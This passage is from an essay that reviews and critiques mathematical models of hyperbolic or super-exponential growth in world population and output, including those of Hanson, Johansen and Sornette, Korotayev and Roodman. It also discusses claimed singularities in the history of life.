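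They supported the power law by comparing it with a single exponential, which is easy to beat. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tested a stronger alternative on 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them also from De Long. He summed four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and associated the first two with hunting and farming and the last with industry. The sum's average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

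Four exponentials have more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so some of this improvement is automatic. But their sum also accelerates over the long run, and it never becomes infinite. It also explains the waves more simply, since the curve will wobble around a smooth trend whenever one mode of growth takes over from another. Hanson's model has its own problems with extrapolation, because a later version with three modes suggested that the next mode could double output in about two weeks.

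Johansen and Sornette fitted an even more flexible formula to the Dow Jones index from 1790 to 1999, using a reconstruction for the years before 1896. The best fit put the singularity in 2053. Two others with nearly the same error gave 2046 and 2067, and two somewhat worse ones gave 2007 and 2009. They had rejected most of the fits because the parameters were unlike those of earlier crashes, so some of the similarity between the waves in the index and in population comes from this selection.

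Johansen and Sornette forecast that the Dow, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned readers to be sceptical of the later figure. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000. The first forecast was only a few years early, but steady growth of 6% a year would also have taken the index to about 35,000 by 2020. The second forecast is a better test, because rising from 40,000 to 100,000 in six years requires growth of about 16% a year. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, the index grew by about 9% a year.

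### How two slower processes can produce a singularity

Johansen and Sornette also explained how several quantities could reach a singularity together. They used a standard growth model with technology, A, and capital, K, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. With population held constant,

dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β

dK/dt = a·A^(1−α)·K^α

The exponents θ and β measure how much existing technology and capital, respectively, contribute to research, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much capital contributes to production. With capital fixed, technology would become infinite only if θ were above 1. With technology fixed, capital would grow more slowly than exponentially.

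To find out what happens when both grow, they tried solutions that become infinite on the same date, with A proportional to (t0 − t)^(−m) and K to (t0 − t)^(−n). Both sides of each equation must then contain the same power of t0 − t, so

m + 1 = θm + βn

n + 1 = (1 − α)m + αn

If θ is below 2 − α, these equations have a positive solution whenever θ + β > 1. For example, if α is 1/2 and θ and β are both 3/4, then m is 5 and n is 3. Neither technology nor capital could grow even exponentially alone, but together they reach infinity because raising both by 1% raises research output by 1.5%.

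Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, give a similar example in which population and technology each grow exponentially if the other is fixed. When both can change, population follows the plain hyperbola.

This is the most useful part of the theory, because it shows that a singularity in population does not require an unusual law for population itself. It also explains why linked quantities would reach a singularity on the same date. But Johansen and Sornette did not measure θ or β. Kremer estimated the exponent corresponding to θ at 2/5, so with a constant population β would have to exceed 3/5 to produce a singularity. The comparison is rough, since Kremer's research equation does not include capital.

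### Rounding, a peak or a crossover

By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades. Johansen and Sornette argued that real systems always depart from the ideal curve before reaching a singularity. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles, and in an ideal model the speed becomes infinite, but friction stops the coin first. They dated the peak in population growth to 1970, about 80 years before the singularity, and pointed out that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years in their data. They therefore saw the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun.

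The coin is a good analogy for why growth had to slow before t0. Physicists can calculate the friction on a coin, but Johansen and Sornette have no equation for its equivalent in population, so almost any slowdown before 2052 would fit their theory. Golosovsky suggests instead that the transition happened between 1960 and 1970, when growth in population and in output above subsistence both peaked.

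Hüsler and Sornette also separated the periods before and after the 1960s. For 1850 to 1965, they found that a power law with δ at about 2 fits population better than an exponential. At that value, doubling the population would quadruple the growth rate, compared with a 44% increase at the 2001 estimate of 0.53. For 1970 to 2008, the two formulas fit equally well, so Hüsler and Sornette preferred the simpler exponential. They expected population to keep growing at about 1% a year and to pass 13 billion by 2079. According to Yakovenko, the United Nations now expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

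Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, when C fell to roughly a quarter of its previous value, and attributes the change to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000 the carbon dioxide level in the atmosphere rose in a straight line with population. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since more people would also burn more fuel. To remove the singularity, Yakovenko limits the population itself, where Kapitza had limited the yearly increase:

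N = C/√((t0 − t)² + τ²)

With t0 = 2030 and τ = 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations figure for November 2026 is already slightly above that peak, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are a little lower. The steep fall has no demographic basis and occurs only because the formula is symmetrical around 2030.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues replace the singularity with a crossover in about 1966. Since then, the growth rate has fallen as if population were moving away from a singularity in 1919, and population has risen roughly in proportion to (t − 1919)^1.1. This curve is almost straight and has no peak. Extended to 2062, it gives about 11.4 billion people, nearly twice Yakovenko's figure, although both formulas fit the past few decades well.

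## Korotayev: two equations for people and technology

In *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, Andrey Korotayev (2005) wrote that Kapitza's model was compact but did not account for the mechanism behind the growth, while Kremer's explained it convincingly but was rather complex. Korotayev kept Kremer's mechanism and reduced it to two short equations. He and his colleagues later added output and literacy. He also concluded from the model's fit to the data that most of humanity had belonged to a single connected system for thousands of years.

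### The equations and their solution

The model is

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N

dK/dt = cNK

Here N is world population, K is the level of technology, and bK is the number of people the Earth can support with that technology. With K fixed, the first equation gives the S-shaped curve that biologists use for animal populations, in which the population grows at a speed set by a until it reaches the ceiling bK. The second equation is Kremer's assumption that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Improving technology keeps raising the ceiling, so the curve never levels off.

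The pair has an exact hyperbolic solution. Suppose the ceiling is

bK = (1/c + 1/a)/(t0 − t)

Technology then grows at the rate 1/(t0 − t). According to the second equation it also grows at the rate cN, so

N = 1/(c(t0 − t))

This satisfies the first equation too. The gap between the ceiling and the population is 1/(a(t0 − t)), and multiplying it by a gives a population growth rate of 1/(t0 − t), which is the growth rate of a hyperbola. The hyperbola constant C is therefore 1/c.

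Korotayev counted people in tens of billions, set a and b to 1, and chose the c that minimized the squared errors. For 1650 to 1962, c was 0.05135, so C is about 195 billion person-years. This means the growth rate rises by 0.51 percentage points per billion people, almost the same as the 0.524 in Kremer's regression.

Korotayev ran the model from four starting dates and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in recorded population that the simulation accounts for. The longest run, from about 25,000 BC, had an R² of 0.962. The table gives the other three, and its last column gives the date at which the solution to the equations becomes infinite, given his starting values.

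| Period | R² | c | Implied C (billion person-years) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1962 | 0.9978 | 0.05135 | 195 | about 2025 |
| 500 BC–AD 1962 | 0.9966 | 0.04093 | 244 | about 2040 |
| 10,000–500 BC | 0.964 | 0.32 | 31 | about 240 BC |

Fitting the earliest period requires a value of c about eight times as large as the second period does. With that value, world population would have become infinite in the third century BC. The R² values in the table therefore belong to three separate curves. The run from 25,000 BC uses a single curve, but, as in Kremer's regression, its R² mostly reflects the last few centuries. Korotayev reports that his model still fits the data before 500 BC better than an exponential does. But Yakovenko, using data that also start in 10,000 BC, found that growth was at first exponential, at about 0.05% a year.

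### Was there already a World System?

Korotayev objected to von Foerster that distant peoples were hardly in contact before 1500, and the objection applies to this model too. He answers that the hyperbola reflects the growth of the World System, his term for the societies linked closely enough for innovations to spread among them. He thinks it began with the first farmers in West Asia around 10,000 BC. By the first century AD, it included regions from the Mediterranean to East Asia and held more than 90% of the world's people, so changes in world population mostly came from changes within it.

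The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein defined such systems by trade in bulk goods, which did not yet travel between China and Europe. Korotayev requires only that useful knowledge spread, as ironworking did when it crossed Eurasia within a few centuries in the first millennium BC. In *Systemic Boundary Issues in the Light of Mathematical Modeling of World-System Evolution*, Korotayev and Zinkina (2017) count societies as one system if an innovation made in one can reach all the others within a millennium. China joined when it adopted wheat, cattle, bronze and the plough from the west in the third and second millennia BC. The Norse voyages to America did not extend the system, because no important technology crossed the Atlantic with them.

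The early evidence doesn't meet this standard. By Korotayev and Zinkina's own dates, farmers in the Near East domesticated wheat at least 10,000 years ago, but the region's crops reached most of Europe only about 7,000 years ago. Chinese rice took more than 4,000 years to reach India. Yet Korotayev writes in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that major innovations typically took centuries to spread before the year 1, decades in the second millennium AD, and years by the late nineteenth century.

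The hyperbola is also questionable evidence of a connected world. Korotayev argues that if humanity were four isolated populations, a fourfold rise in the total would not speed up technology as the model predicts, because the four would not share their inventions. But if each of four equal populations followed his equations separately, each would grow hyperbolically, and so would their total. The only difference would be a C four times as large. Contact between societies should therefore raise c, since each invention reaches more people. But Korotayev's fitted c falls by almost seven eighths after 500 BC, just when he believes the system became much more integrated. He takes the change as a sign of a radical transformation, but it goes in the wrong direction for his explanation. Poor population figures for the early period could also have produced it.

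The spread of crops and metals is good evidence that distant societies influenced one another. This evidence doesn't depend on the hyperbolic growth curve, which adds little to it.

### Why output grew faster than population

The 2005 model has no separate term for income. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, add the surplus, S: income per person above m, the minimum that keeps population constant. They start from Kremer's production function and assume that population grows at the rate aS. Population growth then eats up the surplus unless technology keeps improving, so in the long run S is proportional to the growth rate of technology. That rate is proportional to N, so S should be proportional to N as well. This lets them replace the full model with

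dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

G = mN + SN

where G is world output. The constants a and b are not those of the 2005 model. If S = kN, the first equation becomes dN/dt = akN², which gives the plain hyperbola N = C/(t0 − t). The surplus per person is then kC/(t0 − t), and total surplus output is

SN = kC²/(t0 − t)²

When the remaining time halves, population doubles and surplus output quadruples. As surplus becomes the larger part of output, total output approaches this squared hyperbola.

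Korotayev and Malkov fitted a squared hyperbola to Angus Maddison's estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973 and obtained an R² of 0.9986. The fitted curve becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. A plain hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 1987, fitted output slightly less well, with an R² of 0.9956. The plain hyperbola was the better fit for population, with an R² of 0.9991 compared with 0.9963 for the squared one.

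These differences are too small to choose between the curves. Maddison estimates that output in the year 1 was $102.5 billion, in 1990 dollars. The squared hyperbola gives about $4.4 billion for that year, and the plain hyperbola gives $115 billion. An error of $98 billion hardly affects R² in a series that ends at about $16 trillion, so the curve with the higher R² is too low by a factor of 23 in the year 1. The three-equation model avoids this error because it includes mN, which made up nearly all output in that year.

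But the model depends on a very uncertain starting value. Korotayev and Malkov set the surplus in the year 1 at $4.225 per person, the difference between Maddison's estimate of $444 and an assumed minimum of $440. With Maddison's own subsistence level of $400, the surplus would be ten times as large. Maddison later raised the income estimate to $467, which would make it six times as large. (There also seems to be a misprint in the published constants, since with those values the equations reach infinity around the year 1600.)

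The link between income and population growth has better support, because researchers can check it by comparing countries in a single year. In 1960, among countries with incomes between $440 and $3,500 per person, richer countries tended to have lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.63. As income grows through this range, birth rates stay high or even rise, so population grows faster. Above about $3,500, death rates are already low, and birth rates fall as income rises.

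### Literacy and the end of the acceleration

Korotayev, Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built this reversal into their 2006 book, *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics*. As Graber (2008), in *Review of Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov, and Daria Khaltourina*, describes it, they multiplied population growth by a term that depends on literacy. When almost nobody can read, surplus turns into population growth, and when almost everybody can, it does not. The simplest multiplier with this property is 1 − L, where L is the literate share of the population:

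dN/dt = aSN(1 − L)

The population growth rate is now aS(1 − L). At first S rises faster than 1 − L falls, so growth accelerates. Later 1 − L falls faster than S rises, and growth slows until it stops at full literacy. If the equation for S stays the same, surplus grows only exponentially once the population is constant, so output no longer has a singularity.

Korotayev and his two coauthors argue that the acceleration made this slowdown inevitable, because population could not reach its highest growth rates without economic development, development required widespread literacy, and literate women had fewer children. The model includes literacy, which researchers can compare with birth rates. That comparison doesn't show that literacy alone caused the decline, since incomes, contraception and child survival improved over the same period.

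Graber, who knew two of the authors and had commented on parts of the translation, found the literacy term ingenious but was less convinced by the statistics. Each year's population is close to the previous year's, so the data points are not independent, and two series that both rise steeply will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other. These problems exaggerate both R² and statistical significance. The book's graphs have long runs of points on the same side of the fitted line, which is typical of data points that are not independent. Graber also objected that the authors had not systematically compared the hyperbola with serious alternatives.

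### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman avoided some of these problems by predicting each observation from the one before it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), he modelled world output since 10,000 BC as a process with random shocks that carry forward, so that an epidemic which delays one invention also delays those that build on it. Roughly,

growth rate of output = s·Y^B + d + random shock

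where Y is output and d allows for steady losses or gains. His estimate of 0.55 for B has a standard error of 0.05. Under Korotayev and Malkov's squared hyperbola, B would be 0.5.

The shocks strongly affect the timing. In one of twenty simulated histories, output became infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000. With actual output in 2019 as the starting point, the median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical version of the work, reports dates of 2041 and 2060 for two other samples that go back a million years.

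Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity avoidable, but in the fitted model the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is right, and the equation has no term for limits on growth. When Roodman added depletable natural resources to a related model, it produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

Roodman also tested whether earlier growth could have predicted later growth. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had by then added the earlier growth to the data. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which supports Garfinkel's view of the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, four observations in a row have shown slower growth than the model predicts.

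This is a more demanding test than R², and it reveals failures that a curve fitted to the whole series would hide. But it can't correct the early data. Maddison has few estimates before 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population, so his early output series largely reflects population.

Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely way for growth to accelerate again. More output once led to more people and therefore more inventors, but this link weakened when richer people began to have fewer children. Machines that could do research would restore the link, because output could then pay for more researchers. Davidson (2021) assesses whether AI could raise world growth above 30% a year by 2100 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* One reason to doubt that it could is the evidence, which Roodman discusses,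 that ideas are getting harder to find, so more researchers may not speed up progress.

### A singularity in the history of life

Korotayev later looked for the same curve in the history of life and the universe. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used two lists of turning points. Theodore Modis's 27 events, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made popular, run from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Alexander Panov's list runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. Korotayev measured the pace of change at each event as one divided by the number of years until the next. For Modis's list, the best fit was

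pace = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This gives about one turning point per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Both curves fit their data with an R² of about 0.999.

Kurzweil expected technology to accelerate enormously around such a date. Korotayev expects a slowdown, because population growth began to slow decades before its own singularity. He dates the turn in both population and output to 1973.

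Korotayev doubted the choice and dating of many events, but was persuaded when Modis's and Panov's lists, which had no sources in common, gave almost the same curve. The curves could also match because Modis and Panov chose events in the same way. People tend to list more events from the recent past, and if the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present, the fitted singularity will fall near the present too. Modis and Panov often disagree about which events mattered, so the way they chose them is a plausible source of the shared curve.

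Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, object that Korotayev's work wrongly attributes the milestones and population growth to the same process. In their model, new milestones come from combining any number of earlier ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of milestones, M, so

dM/dt ∝ e^(βM)

This makes the rate of milestones grow hyperbolically, while their total number grows only logarithmically. For population, the total itself grows hyperbolically, which they explain by interactions between pairs of people. They identify these interactions with reproduction, which is doubtful because births depend on the number of actual couples, not possible ones.

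Korotayev had already explained this mathematical difference in an appendix, but still argued for a connection. He cited calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between turning points, while the intervals between them shrank by about the same factor. This match is not separate evidence, because if the time left until a shared singularity shrinks by some factor between turning points, a hyperbolic population must grow by that factor.

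Bellina and colleagues also question the singularity dates. The same models never reach infinity when calculated in separate steps, and they contain nothing that could slow growth. These dates therefore do not indicate when a slowdown will begin.
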